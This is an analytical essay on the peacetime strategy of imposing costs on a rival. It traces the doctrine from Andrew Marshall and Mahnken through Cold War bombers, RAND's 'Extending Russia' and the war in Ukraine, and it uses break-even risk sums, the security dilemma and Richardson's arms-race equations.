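# Imposing costs on a rival: when pressure endangers the side that applies it

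## What it means to impose costs on a rival

Cost imposition is peacetime action meant to make a rival's policy so expensive that the rival gives it up or wastes resources on it. A government may buy weapons that its rival can answer only at great expense, cut the rival off from markets or technology, or arm the rival's enemies. American defence analysts developed the idea into a doctrine in the 1970s and 1980s for use against the Soviet Union, and since about 2012 others have revived it for use against China. It is attractive because a state can gain on its rival without fighting. But the rival decides how to respond, and it may do something other than quietly accept the costs. The side that imposes them may end up poorer, or in a war it wanted to avoid.

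### Competition and rivalry

Officials use "competition" and "rivalry" loosely. In *Understanding the Emerging Era of International Competition*, written for RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the US Air Force, Mazarr, Blake and colleagues reviewed the international relations literature and found no agreed definition of competition. In their own definition, states compete when they try to gain advantage, usually over others who seem to threaten them, by pursuing things that not everyone can have, such as power, security, wealth, influence and status. Strategic competition in this sense stops short of armed conflict and need not involve any wish to injure. The United States and the European Union, for example, compete over key industries while remaining allies.

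Strategic rivalry is a long contest between parties that see each other as their main threat and expect further clashes. *What is Strategic Rivalry?* (Echevarria, 2026) lists the tests that political scientists use: each state sees the relationship as more hostile than cooperative, each has the capacity to challenge the other, and the two repeatedly clash or threaten to. India and Pakistan have met these tests since independence. Echevarria, who directs a centre on strategic competition at the US Army War College, attributes roughly 80 per cent of history's wars to rivals.

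Echevarria also counts how rivalries since 1815 ended. In 76 cases the two sides de-escalated with both still able to compete. In another 62, one side lost its capacity to compete and acknowledged the loss, 48 times through military defeat or internal collapse and 14 times by conceding without a fight. He concludes that the United States needs a strategy to knock its rivals out of the contest, but his count gives that advice rather weak support. More than half of these rivalries ended in de-escalation, and because he puts battlefield defeat and economic collapse in one category, the total doesn't show how many rivals fell to peacetime pressure.

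### From RAND to the Pentagon

The doctrine owes most to Andrew Marshall, who became RAND's director of strategic studies in 1968 and later ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon unit that compares American and rival forces. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a history commissioned by the Pentagon, traces his approach to an interest in how organisations behave and to the Harvard Business School's work on corporate strategy. In April 1972 Marshall published a RAND report on long-term competition with the Soviet Union. He expected the arms competition to be prolonged and "for planning purposes, endless". *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile essay in The National Interest, criticises that phrase.

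If the contest has no end and both sides have limited money, whether a given weapon beats its Soviet counterpart matters less than whether the United States should compete in that area at all. The summary of Marshall's report, which Stephan Albrecht translated into German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), contains an early form of the idea of cost imposition. Marshall thought the United States could probably, to some extent, push the Soviet Union into spending more in chosen areas, and that money spent there would not go to things more dangerous to Americans.

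Marshall also worried, in a part of the summary that gets less attention, that the United States might be the side that could no longer afford the race, because its own weapons kept getting more expensive. Another neglected part rejects the common view that each arsenal grew in close response to the other. The better classified studies, he wrote, showed slower and more complicated interactions, with many organisations on each side pursuing different aims. That gives reason to doubt that Washington could push Soviet spending where it wanted, because a bureaucracy that reacts slowly and for its own reasons is hard to steer from outside.

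Marshall saw pressure as only one part of policy. His list of likely American aims included keeping the competition stable, staying within arms control agreements and lowering the chance of accidental war or rapid escalation. But he expected American conduct to shape the arms race more than any treaty would, and he dismissed the idea of holding back a weapon in the hope that Moscow would do the same.

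Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, made the approach official in February 1986, when he announced that "competitive strategies" would be a major theme of his department. A later chapter by Andre, in *Competitive Strategies*, describes the method. Planners were to look 15 to 20 years ahead or more and match enduring American strengths against enduring Soviet weaknesses, where "enduring" meant hard to change soon. They might encourage the Soviets to spend on defensive rather than offensive forces, or to keep forces that the United States could easily defeat, such as air defences at fixed sites. Regularly modernising American aircraft would make existing Soviet equipment obsolete. By January 1989, on Andre's account, the programme had fallen out of favour and almost stopped working.

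The idea of imposing costs on a rival returned as China's military power grew and American defence budgets shrank. Kenneth Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, first encountered it as an analyst in the Pentagon. In the preface to *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, Ekman (2014) describes comparing two fighter programmes, one of them plainly better value. A colleague defended the other on the ground that it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman did not understand the argument, could not answer it, and gave way. He complained that the phrase had become a buzzword, but it remained in use. Mahnken (2014) wrote a primer, *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, with Asia in mind, and Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* lists officers' theses from 2026 that still use the idea. In one of them, Harry Baumeister proposes many cheap satellites instead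 of a few very expensive ones, so that an enemy would spend more on attacking the network than it could gain.

### Four families and three moves

In *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, Thomas Mahnken (2017) sorts peacetime strategies into four families that a government can combine, and cost imposition is one of them.

Cost imposition leaves a rival able to reach its goal but makes doing so costly enough that accommodation looks better, or it draws the rival into wasteful or harmless activity. Denial aims to convince the rival's leaders that they cannot reach their goal by military means, as Taiwan could try to do by hardening the island against Chinese attack. The line between the two is blurry. Mahnken himself says that a state practising denial must show that an aggressor cannot succeed "at an acceptable cost".

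Attacking a rival's strategy means leading the rival to defeat itself, or at least to lose faith in its plans. Mahnken's example is AirLand Battle, an American war-fighting doctrine of the 1970s and 1980s that exploited the Soviet army's need to plan operations in detail beforehand and Soviet fears for the homeland. Attacking a rival's political system means influencing the factions inside it. Mahnken's example is Reagan's 1983 Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. It set off an argument in Moscow in which the advocates of a high-technology contest at first prevailed, then lost credibility when they could not produce the weapons. How much these efforts contributed to the end of the Cold War remains in dispute.

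Cost imposition, as Mahnken describes it, can aim either to make a rival stop or to make it carry on wastefully. A measure that achieves one aim may defeat the other. *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman 2015) draws on a 1967 essay on inflicting costs in which the economist Thomas Schelling saw this problem. Small differences in how badly a rival wants a capability can produce large differences in its response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new American bomber doubles the price of each unit of protection for Soviet airspace. If Soviet planners then buy a quarter less protection, their total spending rises by half. If they buy three-quarters less, their spending falls by half, which leaves their airspace more exposed but frees money for missiles aimed at the United States. The side applying pressure therefore has to know in advance how its rival will respond.

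Deterrence threatens harm if the rival acts, and when it succeeds nobody carries out the threat. Coercion by threat adds a demand and, at least by implication, an offer to stop once the rival complies. Cost imposition needs neither a demand nor an offer. The rival bears the cost now, in peacetime, often from its own budget and by its own decision, and if the pressing side has made no demand, the rival cannot end the pressure by conceding. Attrition wears down an enemy's forces in war. One of the 2026 theses on the Air University list, by Andrea Bellavia, recommends decoy ships and drones that would lead China to waste expensive missiles. This is mostly attrition, though Chinese planners might buy more missiles in peacetime to allow for it. Real measures often fit more than one of these categories. A bomber fleet deters nuclear attack by threatening retaliation, and it also makes the other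 side spend money on air defence.

For planning purposes, Mahnken breaks a competition into three moves. The pressing side acts, with at least a rough idea of how its rival may, or perhaps must, respond. The rival responds, and how and when it does so reveals something about its priorities. The pressing side then acts again to exploit that response. The second move matters most, and the rival chooses it. Mahnken warns that competitors will respond in unexpected ways and try to steer the contest towards their own strengths.

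Mahnken's tests of success follow from this. The costs should be low for the side that imposes them and high enough for the rival that it eventually changes its behaviour. The pressing side should gain options while the rival loses them, and the rival's most dangerous options should become unattractive. The pressing side should also set the pace and make the rival react. Mahnken wrote in 2017 that the United States had recently performed poorly by these tests, and that rivals had been imposing costs on it.

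### Bombers and Soviet air defence

The standard example of successful cost imposition concerns American bombers. In January 1966 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, cited the costs that bombers would impose on the Soviet Union as part of the case for buying them. Ekman also complains that histories of cost imposition record mostly successes, some of which may have looked deliberate only afterwards. McNamara's statement partly weakens that objection here because it shows intent at the time.

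The first American move was to buy and keep a fleet of aircraft able to reach Soviet territory from bases at home and abroad. In response, according to figures Ekman collects, the Soviets fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft artillery systems, many radars and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of them interceptors with no other use. Weinberger's department put Soviet spending on the missiles alone at $120 billion. The United States then changed how its bombers got through, first by flying low and later by using stealth, which hides an aircraft from radar. Each change reduced the value of defences that the Soviets had already paid for.

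Andrew Krepinevich and two co-authors at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argued that the B-1 bomber forced the Soviet military to put resources into air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities", according to Foreign Policy's *CSBA Strategists Explain How a Weapon Can Help You Win* (2012).

Ekman calculated that the United States spent about $128 billion in 1987 dollars buying bombers and tankers, from the B-47 to the B-2. That was more than the $120 billion its rival spent.

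The comparison is crude and errs in both directions. The American figure omits crews, bases, operations and upgrades, while the Soviet figure omits radars, guns and interceptors. The United States also wanted bombers to carry nuclear weapons and would have bought many of them however the Soviets responded, so counting the whole fleet as a cost of the strategy is unfair to its advocates. They can also fairly argue that equal spending would burden the smaller Soviet economy more. But Soviet prices were not market prices, so any dollar figure for Soviet spending is an estimate.

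A worse difficulty is that Moscow was already spending heavily on air defence before the programmes that supposedly induced the spending. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, almost six years before McNamara made his case and well before anyone designed the B-1. Marshall himself had studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending with his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus. Balzer (2024) recounts that they concluded the German invasion of 1941 had predisposed the Soviets to invest heavily in defending their territory against air attack. Air defence was also a separate service with a leading place in the Soviet military, so it had a permanent lobby for money.

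Andre sees the deep Soviet habit of buying air defences as a reason to choose bombers. He holds that the best competitive strategy exploits a predisposition the rival already has, because the response is then predictable. That is a sound way to pick a target, but it weakens the evidence that the bombers had an effect, since a government with that habit would have bought many air defences anyway. The relevant comparison is between the extra that Soviet leaders spent because of the American programmes and the extra that Washington spent to provoke them. The $120 billion and the $128 billion are totals, so neither can be used for that comparison. Even Krepinevich and his co-authors, in a passage Ekman quotes, say only that the bomber and stealth programmes of the 1970s made the Soviets pay more to "continue guarding" their airspace.

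The claim that air defence starved Soviet offensive forces also needs more support. According to Weinberger's own report to Congress, Soviet military spending was 50 per cent higher than American spending in the decade before his initiative, and Ekman notes that this bought the Soviets numerical superiority in a wide array of capabilities. Perhaps they would have built still more without the burden of air defence, but showing that would require Soviet budget records and some account of what planners in Moscow thought they were responding to. Mahnken wrote in 2012 that nobody had made a detailed case study of the exchange, let alone one using Russian material. Ekman, who did his own calculations, went no further than calling it "a qualified success".

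## How pressure can harm the side that applies it

The Soviet Union answered American bombers by buying air defences, which could not hurt anyone in the United States. Washington could hardly have asked for a better answer, but Moscow was free to give others. It could have spent the same money on missiles, or started trouble in Berlin. The argument for combining pressure with restraint begins from that freedom and has four premises:

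1. A pressed rival has answers other than concession.
2. Some of those answers cost the pressing side more than the pressure gains.
3. Limiting measures, meaning the channels, rules and agreements that keep a rivalry from turning into war, make those answers rarer or milder.
4. Limiting measures take away less of the gain than the harm they prevent.

If all four are true, a state that presses a rival should also adopt limiting measures. But the four together don't settle whether pressure is worthwhile, with or without those measures. A hawk can accept that rivals retaliate and that hotlines and treaties reduce the harm, and still object that a treaty means giving up the weapons the rival finds hardest to match, which were the reason for applying pressure.

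Pressure harms the side that applies it mainly in four ways. The rival may arm in return, perhaps more cheaply than the pressing side did, and so begin a spiral in which each side's fear increases the other's. It may strike first, because it expects an attack or expects to be weaker later. It may retaliate in kind, as China has done against American trade restrictions. Pressure can also make accidental war more likely, because the two sides' forces operate closer together and have less time to check a false warning.

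### A break-even sum

Suppose pressure on a rival yields gains worth 60 and costs 20 to apply, in arbitrary units, and a war with that rival would cost 10,000. If the pressure adds *p* to the probability of war, its expected value is 60 − 20 − 10,000*p*, which is zero when *p* is 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. If the pressure raises the probability of war by more than that, the government applying it makes an expected loss, even though the gains are three times the cost of applying it.

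Milder responses from the rival lower that threshold. If the rival arms in return and the pressing side must spend another 15 units to restore its position, the margin shrinks to 25 units and the break-even risk to 0.25 per cent. Small annual risks also accumulate, so an extra 0.05 per cent a year comes to about 0.5 per cent over ten years.

By the same arithmetic, whether limiting measures are worthwhile depends on how dangerous the pressure is. If pressure alone adds 0.5 per cent to the chance of war, its expected value is 40 − 50, a loss of 10. A hotline and some rules for encounters at sea cut the added risk to 0.2 per cent, but they also restrict the pressing side, which reduces its gain by 10. The expected value is now 40 − 10 − 20, a net gain of 10. If the pressure had added only 0.05 per cent, cutting that to 0.02 per cent would have reduced the expected loss from war by only 3, while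 still reducing the gain by 10.

Only the 20 in this sum comes from anything like accounting records. Estimating the gain means guessing what the rival would have done without the pressure, the same problem that makes the bomber figures unreliable. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the cost of a nuclear war, and the break-even risk depends on that figure, falling from 4 per cent at 1,000 units to 0.04 per cent at 100,000. The added risk is the hardest to estimate because it is the difference between two probabilities that nobody has observed. No analyst can tell whether it is 0.2 per cent, which would make the policy a success, or 0.6 per cent, which would make it a failure.

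To do this sum, advocates of a policy must state how they think it changes the risk of war, though the sum alone can't settle whether the policy is right. They may believe that pressure reduces the risk. If arming a threatened country makes an attack on it less likely, *p* is negative, and each tenth of a percentage point by which the risk falls adds 10 units of benefit. Much of the disagreement about Ukraine is over whether *p* was positive or negative.

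Pressure may add the most risk where it looks most promising. Rovner (2018), in *Competitive Strategies Against Russia Are Seductive, Dangerous, and Unnecessary*, cites Stephen Rosen's criteria for a good target: a state that already sees the United States as an adversary, reacts strongly to American moves and tends to overreact. Russia fitted these criteria well. But a government that overreacts to a new missile by overspending may overreact in other ways too, and Rovner concluded that the traits that made Russia look vulnerable were the reasons to leave it alone. He argued that such strategies work through fear and suit calm periods, when the side applying pressure has some control over the effects of that fear. Relations were not calm in 2018, when American and Russian forces were backing opposite sides in Syria.

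Rovner also doubted that Washington understood Russia well enough to predict its responses. Many American officials believed that Russian doctrine called for early use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war, but specialists who had examined it disagreed. He also thought the aims of pressure conflicted. A militarily weaker Russia might make Europe safer, but an unstable Russian regime might take greater risks against NATO. Economic pain might tempt Vladimir Putin to threaten force to rally support at home.

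### RAND's ratings for Russia

The year after Rovner's essay, RAND published a systematic attempt at this kind of accounting. Dobbins, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Russia*, a study for the US Army, looked for nonviolent ways to make Russia overextend itself, militarily, economically or politically. They first analysed what Russian leaders were anxious about and where the country was vulnerable. A panel of experts then helped them develop possible measures, and they rated each one high, medium or low on its benefits, its costs and risks, and its likelihood of success. A selection from their summary gives the flavour:

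| Measure | Benefits | Costs and risks | Likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinder petroleum exports | High | Low | High |
| Impose sanctions | High | High | High |
| Weapons on "new physical principles", such as lasers | High | High | High |
| Provide lethal aid to Ukraine | High | High | Medium |
| Promote regime change in Belarus | High | High | Low |
| Improve European NATO members' ground forces | High | Low | Low |
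| Break out of nuclear arms control agreements | Medium | High | Low |

The team ranked increasing US oil production as the best option. It could lower the world price, and with it the revenue that pays for the Russian state, without anyone else's agreement and probably with some benefit to the US economy. Sanctions could hurt Russia faster and more deeply, but only if the European Union joined in. The team thought arming Ukraine was the most feasible way to increase the burden of Russia's foreign commitments, but also very risky.

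The ratings rest on the researchers' judgement. Dobbins and colleagues say that they did not estimate the measures' costs in dollars and that future work should. A bigger problem is that the ratings combine costs and risks in one column. A sure expense and a small chance of catastrophe are both rated "high", though the break-even calculation depends on separating them. Readers also can't subtract a high cost from a high benefit, so the ratings don't show whether sanctions or arms for Ukraine would be worth it.

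"Success" here means only that Russia becomes overextended, whether or not the United States ends up better off. Dobbins and colleagues note that the purpose of building new American missiles would be to bring Russia back into compliance with the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, so building them would succeed in extending Russia only if they had first failed at that purpose. Russia would also be more extended if it seized more of Ukraine, but Dobbins and colleagues say repeatedly that this would be a serious setback for American policy.

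*Extending Russia* describes most of the measures it examines as escalatory in some sense. It warns that more American missile defence would probably cost a good deal more than the extra missiles and warheads Russia would buy in reply. Weapons able to defeat Russian air defences might lead Moscow to consider attacking before the United States could deploy them, or to adopt a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning alone, which leaves more room for accidents. A campaign against the regime's legitimacy might bring more Russian subversion of Western democracies. James Dobbins, the lead author, publicly repeated that extending Russia for its own sake was mostly not a sufficient reason to act, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

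RAND's *Extending Russia* was most specific about this danger in Ukraine, where Russia had been fighting through separatists in the eastern Donbas region since 2014. More American weapons would certainly increase Russia's spending and casualties. But Russia was next door and cared more about the outcome, so it could respond at each step with more force than Washington would want to match. It might send in more troops and push deeper, perhaps before the weapons arrived. The result could be heavy Ukrainian casualties, lost territory, refugees and a bad peace. One Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Medynskyi, had argued that Russia could not afford another large campaign because of low oil prices, sanctions and the war in Syria. The report rightly cautioned that this might be too optimistic. It advised judging arms for Ukraine mainly by whether they would help end the Donbas war on acceptable terms.

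After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian officials and their sympathisers presented the RAND study as an American plan for the war. RAND warned readers on its website that they had mischaracterised it. The study does list ways to hurt Russia, and it describes the Ukrainian army as "bleeding" Russia in the Donbas, which gave propagandists passages to quote. But it expressly declines to recommend a policy, and Washington had approved the sale of lethal weapons to Ukraine in December 2017, more than a year before RAND published the study.

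In September 2022 another document, a forgery, appeared under RAND's name. It was dated 25 January 2022 and described a plan to wreck the European economy through war, sanctions and the loss of Russian gas, for America's benefit. Haag, a fact-checker at Logically Facts, traces its spread through Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish site that published an English version the day after RAND called it a fake. Atienza (2022), in *Did The RAND Corporation Report That the U.S. Was 'Weakening Germany'?*, also found no evidence that the report existed.

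### Did arming Ukraine provoke Russia, or fail to deter it?

On one reading, Western pressure led Russia to invade Ukraine on 24 February 2022. NATO had moved towards Russia's borders and held out the prospect of Ukrainian membership, American instructors were training Ukrainian troops, and American anti-tank missiles had begun to arrive in 2018. Those who hold this view point out that Washington would not tolerate Russian forces in Mexico. A leader in Putin's position might have decided to attack before Ukraine became too strong.

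The RAND warning that Russia might escalate ahead of American aid fits this reading, but the chronology fits it less well. Russia took Crimea and entered the Donbas in 2014, when Ukraine had no American weapons and its own law barred it from joining military alliances. The American security assistance that followed was modest. Dobbins and colleagues put it at $600 million from 2014 to 2016, spent on training and nonlethal equipment such as radars and radios. They also thought Ukraine was unlikely to join NATO in the foreseeable future, because the alliance requires unanimity.

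In *Denying Russia's Only Strategy for Success*, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that favours aid to Ukraine, calls the provocation claim false and part of a Kremlin effort to keep Americans uninvolved. The Kremlin certainly has an interest in spreading the claim, which is a reason to treat it with care but does not settle whether it is true.

The opposite reading is that the West gave too little. Russian columns drove on Kyiv with supplies for a short campaign, which suggests that Putin's planners expected little resistance. If so, Ukraine's weapons had not convinced them that an invasion would fail, and larger deliveries before 2022 might have. Western governments found money quickly after the invasion, committing about 84.2 billion euros by September 2022, according to a figure Atienza cites from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. But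 a big arming programme takes years, and Russia would have seen it happening and might have attacked earlier, in 2019 for example.

Both readings may be partly right. American aid from 2014 to 2021 was visible enough to feed Russian fears but too small to change Russian plans, which may be worse than giving either nothing or a great deal. Nobody can test how Russia would have acted with a different amount of aid. But the evidence that American weapons caused the invasion is thin, since Russia had already used force against Ukraine in 2014 without them. The weapons did not prevent the invasion, though this is little evidence of what more of them would have done.

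Restraint also failed to prevent Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In the months before the invasion, the Biden administration negotiated with Moscow, ruled out sending American troops to fight and published intelligence about Russian preparations. Gurantz (2024) argues that this combination denied Russia the excuses it was looking for and made clear which side was the aggressor. It probably helped to hold the Western coalition together, but a rival that has already decided on war can ignore such restraint.

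### Pressure on a nuclear power at war

Once the war began, Western aid was partly denial, meant to stop Russia from conquering Ukraine. It also imposed costs on Russia on a scale that no peacetime programme had approached. In April 2022 Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, said he wanted to see Russia weakened so much that it could not do such a thing again. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system behind most international payments. That December they barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel.

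Russia retaliated by cutting its gas supplies to Europe, and European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros shielding households and firms from higher prices. The war also drove up the price of oil, so Russian state revenue from oil and gas rose in 2022, whereas RAND's best-rated measure was meant to reduce it. The Russian economy shrank slightly that year and grew the next, as the government spent heavily on arms production.

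The danger of a wider war seemed greatest that autumn. In September Ukrainian forces routed the Russians in the Kharkiv region. Putin called up 300,000 reservists and declared that Russia would use every means available to defend its territory, adding that this was not a bluff. He then claimed four more Ukrainian regions as Russian territory. In October his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned Western counterparts to allege that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". They saw the allegation as a possible pretext for escalation. Joe Biden said in public that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

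American officials answered largely in private. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in late September that Washington had told the Kremlin directly what catastrophic consequences would follow if Russia used nuclear weapons. Austin spoke to Shoigu twice in October after months without contact, and the two countries' military chiefs also talked. In November William Burns, the CIA director, met Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara to deliver the warning in person.

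Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. The contacts may have helped, and they required almost no concessions from Ukraine and its backers, since Burns was not there to negotiate over territory. But China's leader, Xi Jinping, had also spoken out against nuclear threats, and Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson in November without the collapse that American officials had feared most. It is also possible that Putin never meant to carry out his threats.

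No one knows how large the risk was. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that White House estimates of the chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon rose from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50. Using such a weapon in Ukraine would not by itself be the 10,000-unit war assumed in the break-even calculation. But if one such use in ten led to war between Russia and NATO, even the 5 per cent estimate implies a 0.5 per cent risk of that war, which is above break-even. Since the danger arose because Ukraine was winning with Western weapons, most of it counts as added risk. Biden kept sending the weapons, presumably because he valued defeating a Russian conquest in Europe at far more than three times its cost, or trusted the warnings to reduce the risk.

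Nearly five years without a war between Russia and NATO do not prove him right about the risk. Even if Western aid had added 2 percentage points to the chance of such a war every year, five times the annual break-even figure, there would still have been about a 90 per cent chance of five years without one.

Biden also held some weapons back. Long-range missiles, Western tanks and F-16 fighters reached Ukraine only after months or years of argument, partly because of fears about how Russia might respond. This restraint was one-sided, but like a treaty it raises the question of how much of the gain from pressure was lost. Ukraine's supporters think a great deal was lost, because Russia used the time to dig in. Others worried more about the length of the war. In January 2023 Samuel Charap and Miranda Priebe, also of RAND, argued that the harm to the United States from a long war would outweigh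 the possible benefits. Just World News, a foreign-affairs blog, noted the contrast between their argument and *Extending Russia*.

Ukraine's General Staff counted 1,658,374 Russian personnel losses by 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026). This total comes from Russia's enemy and does not separate the dead from the wounded. In November alone Russia lost almost 70,000 men killed or seriously wounded, the most since the full-scale invasion began, according to a Bloomberg report that the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна summarises in *Втрати Росії в листопаді стали найбільшими з початку вторгнення*. i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) relays a Western assessment that the year's killed and seriously wounded would reach 500,000, and an official's view that Russia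 would need a broader mobilisation to replace men at the current rate.

LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* reports that at least 100,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 16,000 civilians have died and that Russia controls about a fifth of the country. The United States has lost no troops in combat there. Congress approved roughly $175 billion in connection with the war up to April 2024, and by late 2026 Donald Trump was telling European leaders to stop arming Ukraine. Counting only American gains and losses makes the harm to the side applying pressure look small, because it leaves out Ukraine. Ukraine chose to fight and asked for the weapons, but it has suffered most of the losses on the Western side.

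The pressure has not yet produced a concession. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, and that no date had been set for another round as of 4 December. According to Culverwell (2026) in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*, CIA director John Ratcliffe thinks Putin may have to consider diplomacy if the offensive fails. Even that forecast depends on denial, meaning that Russia finds it cannot win, rather than on the harm it has already suffered.

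## Fear and counter-arming

Much of the argument over Ukraine is about what motivated Russian leaders. Western pressure made them more dangerous if they feared NATO, but it was too weak if they simply wanted Ukrainian land. Scholars of international politics had analyzed both possibilities decades earlier, in work on the Soviet Union and the two world wars.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each acquires power to protect itself. Even if no state wants conquest, its neighbours can't be sure what the power is for, so they feel less safe and acquire more of their own, which alarms the first state in turn.

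*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard statement of the idea that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder who fears burglars can bar the windows without alarming law-abiding people, but a country that needs a navy to protect its imports, as Britain did, can use the same ships to cut off other countries' imports.

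Jervis quotes a British army officer's 1903 memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The officer concluded that Britain should build its railway, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build one.

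### A frightened rival and a greedy one

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of what pressure does. In the spiral model, the rival's leaders want to keep what they have and are afraid, so they see new missiles on their border as preparation for an attack and arm in reply. The pressing side takes the reply as proof of hostility and presses harder, when it should have offered reassurance. In the deterrence model, the rival's leaders want something that belongs to others and are looking for weakness, so concessions encourage them and firmness stops them.

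Deploying the same missiles is therefore a mistake against a frightened rival and good policy against a greedy one. In the earlier break-even sum, pressure gained 60 units, cost 20 to apply, and risked a war costing 10,000. Suppose that pressing a frightened rival raises the chance of war by one percentage point, while pressing a greedy one lowers it by half a point. On balance, pressure then loses 60 units if the rival is certainly afraid, gains 90 if it is certainly greedy, and breaks even if there is a 60 per cent chance that it is afraid.

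It is often hard to tell from a rival's behaviour whether it is aggressive or frightened, because both kinds of rival arm when pressed. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate hearing that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet aggression. Jervis uses the exchange to show how officials who are sure of their own good intentions misread a frightened rival.

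People may also lean towards the deterrence model before they look at any evidence. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this with Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy in four studies: an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Quick, intuitive thinking was associated with retaliation and the deterrence model, and careful thinking with diplomacy. A leader's gut feeling that a rival understands only force is weak evidence that it does, though the feeling may be right in a particular case.

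### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis gives two conditions that decide how bad the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can answer its neighbour's new arms with a smaller purchase, the neighbour's next purchase is smaller still, and the arms race dies out. It also matters whether existing forces do better by striking first, because that gives a frightened government a reason to attack during a crisis.

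The other condition is whether anyone can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns can't be used to invade a neighbour, but ships, aircraft and advanced AI can serve either purpose. Where the difference is visible, a peaceful state can choose to buy only defences, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives warning of its plans.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
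|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors | States still alarm each other, but moderate forces can keep both safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression can succeed | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

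Leaders act on what they believe about these conditions, and they are sometimes badly wrong. Before 1914, European governments thought that attackers had a great advantage, so each wanted to mobilise first. In fact, trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood their weapons. Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, but he considers the mistaken belief that it is easy the more urgent problem.

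With nuclear weapons, defensive measures can seem more threatening than offensive weapons. Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on its ability to retaliate. Missiles on hidden submarines provide that ability and, with the accuracy available in 1978, threatened few of the other side's missiles. Missile defences over cities and fleets that hunt submarines look like preparation for a first strike because they would weaken the victim's retaliation. The RAND team therefore expected Russia to respond to more American missile defence with more missiles.

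In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Schelling (1967) applied similar reasoning to pressure. A rival that can't afford both to defend its own cities and to threaten the other side's may be indifferent between the two, but the side applying the pressure won't be. Pressure can also change how the rival divides a fixed budget between missiles and the sites that shelter them. In one version of Schelling's model, making sites more expensive to protect leaves the rival with slightly fewer missiles, but with a minor change, the rival ends up with more.

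### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the arithmetic of counter-arming. Let *x* be the pressing side's level of arms and *y* the rival's. With one set of invented numbers, his equations are:

change in *x* = 0.4*y* − 0.5*x* + 10

change in *y* = 0.4*x* − 0.5*y* + 10

The 0.4 is reaction, or how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The 0.5 is fatigue, or how strongly the expense of a side's existing arms slows its further arming. The 10 is grievance, which covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the other side's current forces. Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens here when each side has 100.

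Suppose the pressing side imposes sanctions or arms the rival's enemies, and this raises the rival's grievance to 15. With the pressing side still at 100, the rival heads for 110. The pressing side reacts by heading for 108, the rival then heads for about 116, and so on in shrinking steps until the rival settles near 128 and the pressing side near 122. The rival would have added only 10 units if the pressing side had stayed at 100, but their reactions to each other raised the increase to about 28.

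The rival has added 28 units and the pressing side 22. The pressing side has gained nothing it lacked before the pressure began, and it now faces a better armed and more resentful rival. An advocate of cost imposition could still be content, because the rival has added more and a richer country can bear its share more easily.

The result is sensitive to how strongly the two sides react. If reaction is 0.45 on each side, the race starts from a resting point of 200 instead of 100, and the same rise in the rival's grievance adds about 50 units to each side. At 0.5 or above, with any positive grievance, there is no resting point, and both sides' arms grow until something outside the equations stops them. In general, this happens when the product of the two reaction numbers equals or exceeds the product of the two fatigue numbers.

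The pressing side can also react less. If it halves its own reaction to 0.2 while the rival keeps its higher grievance, its arms settle near 47 and the rival's near 68. Both spend far less, but the pressing side's arms fall from 96 per cent of the rival's to 70 per cent. This is an excellent trade-off against a frightened rival, but a greedy one might see the wider gap as an opportunity.

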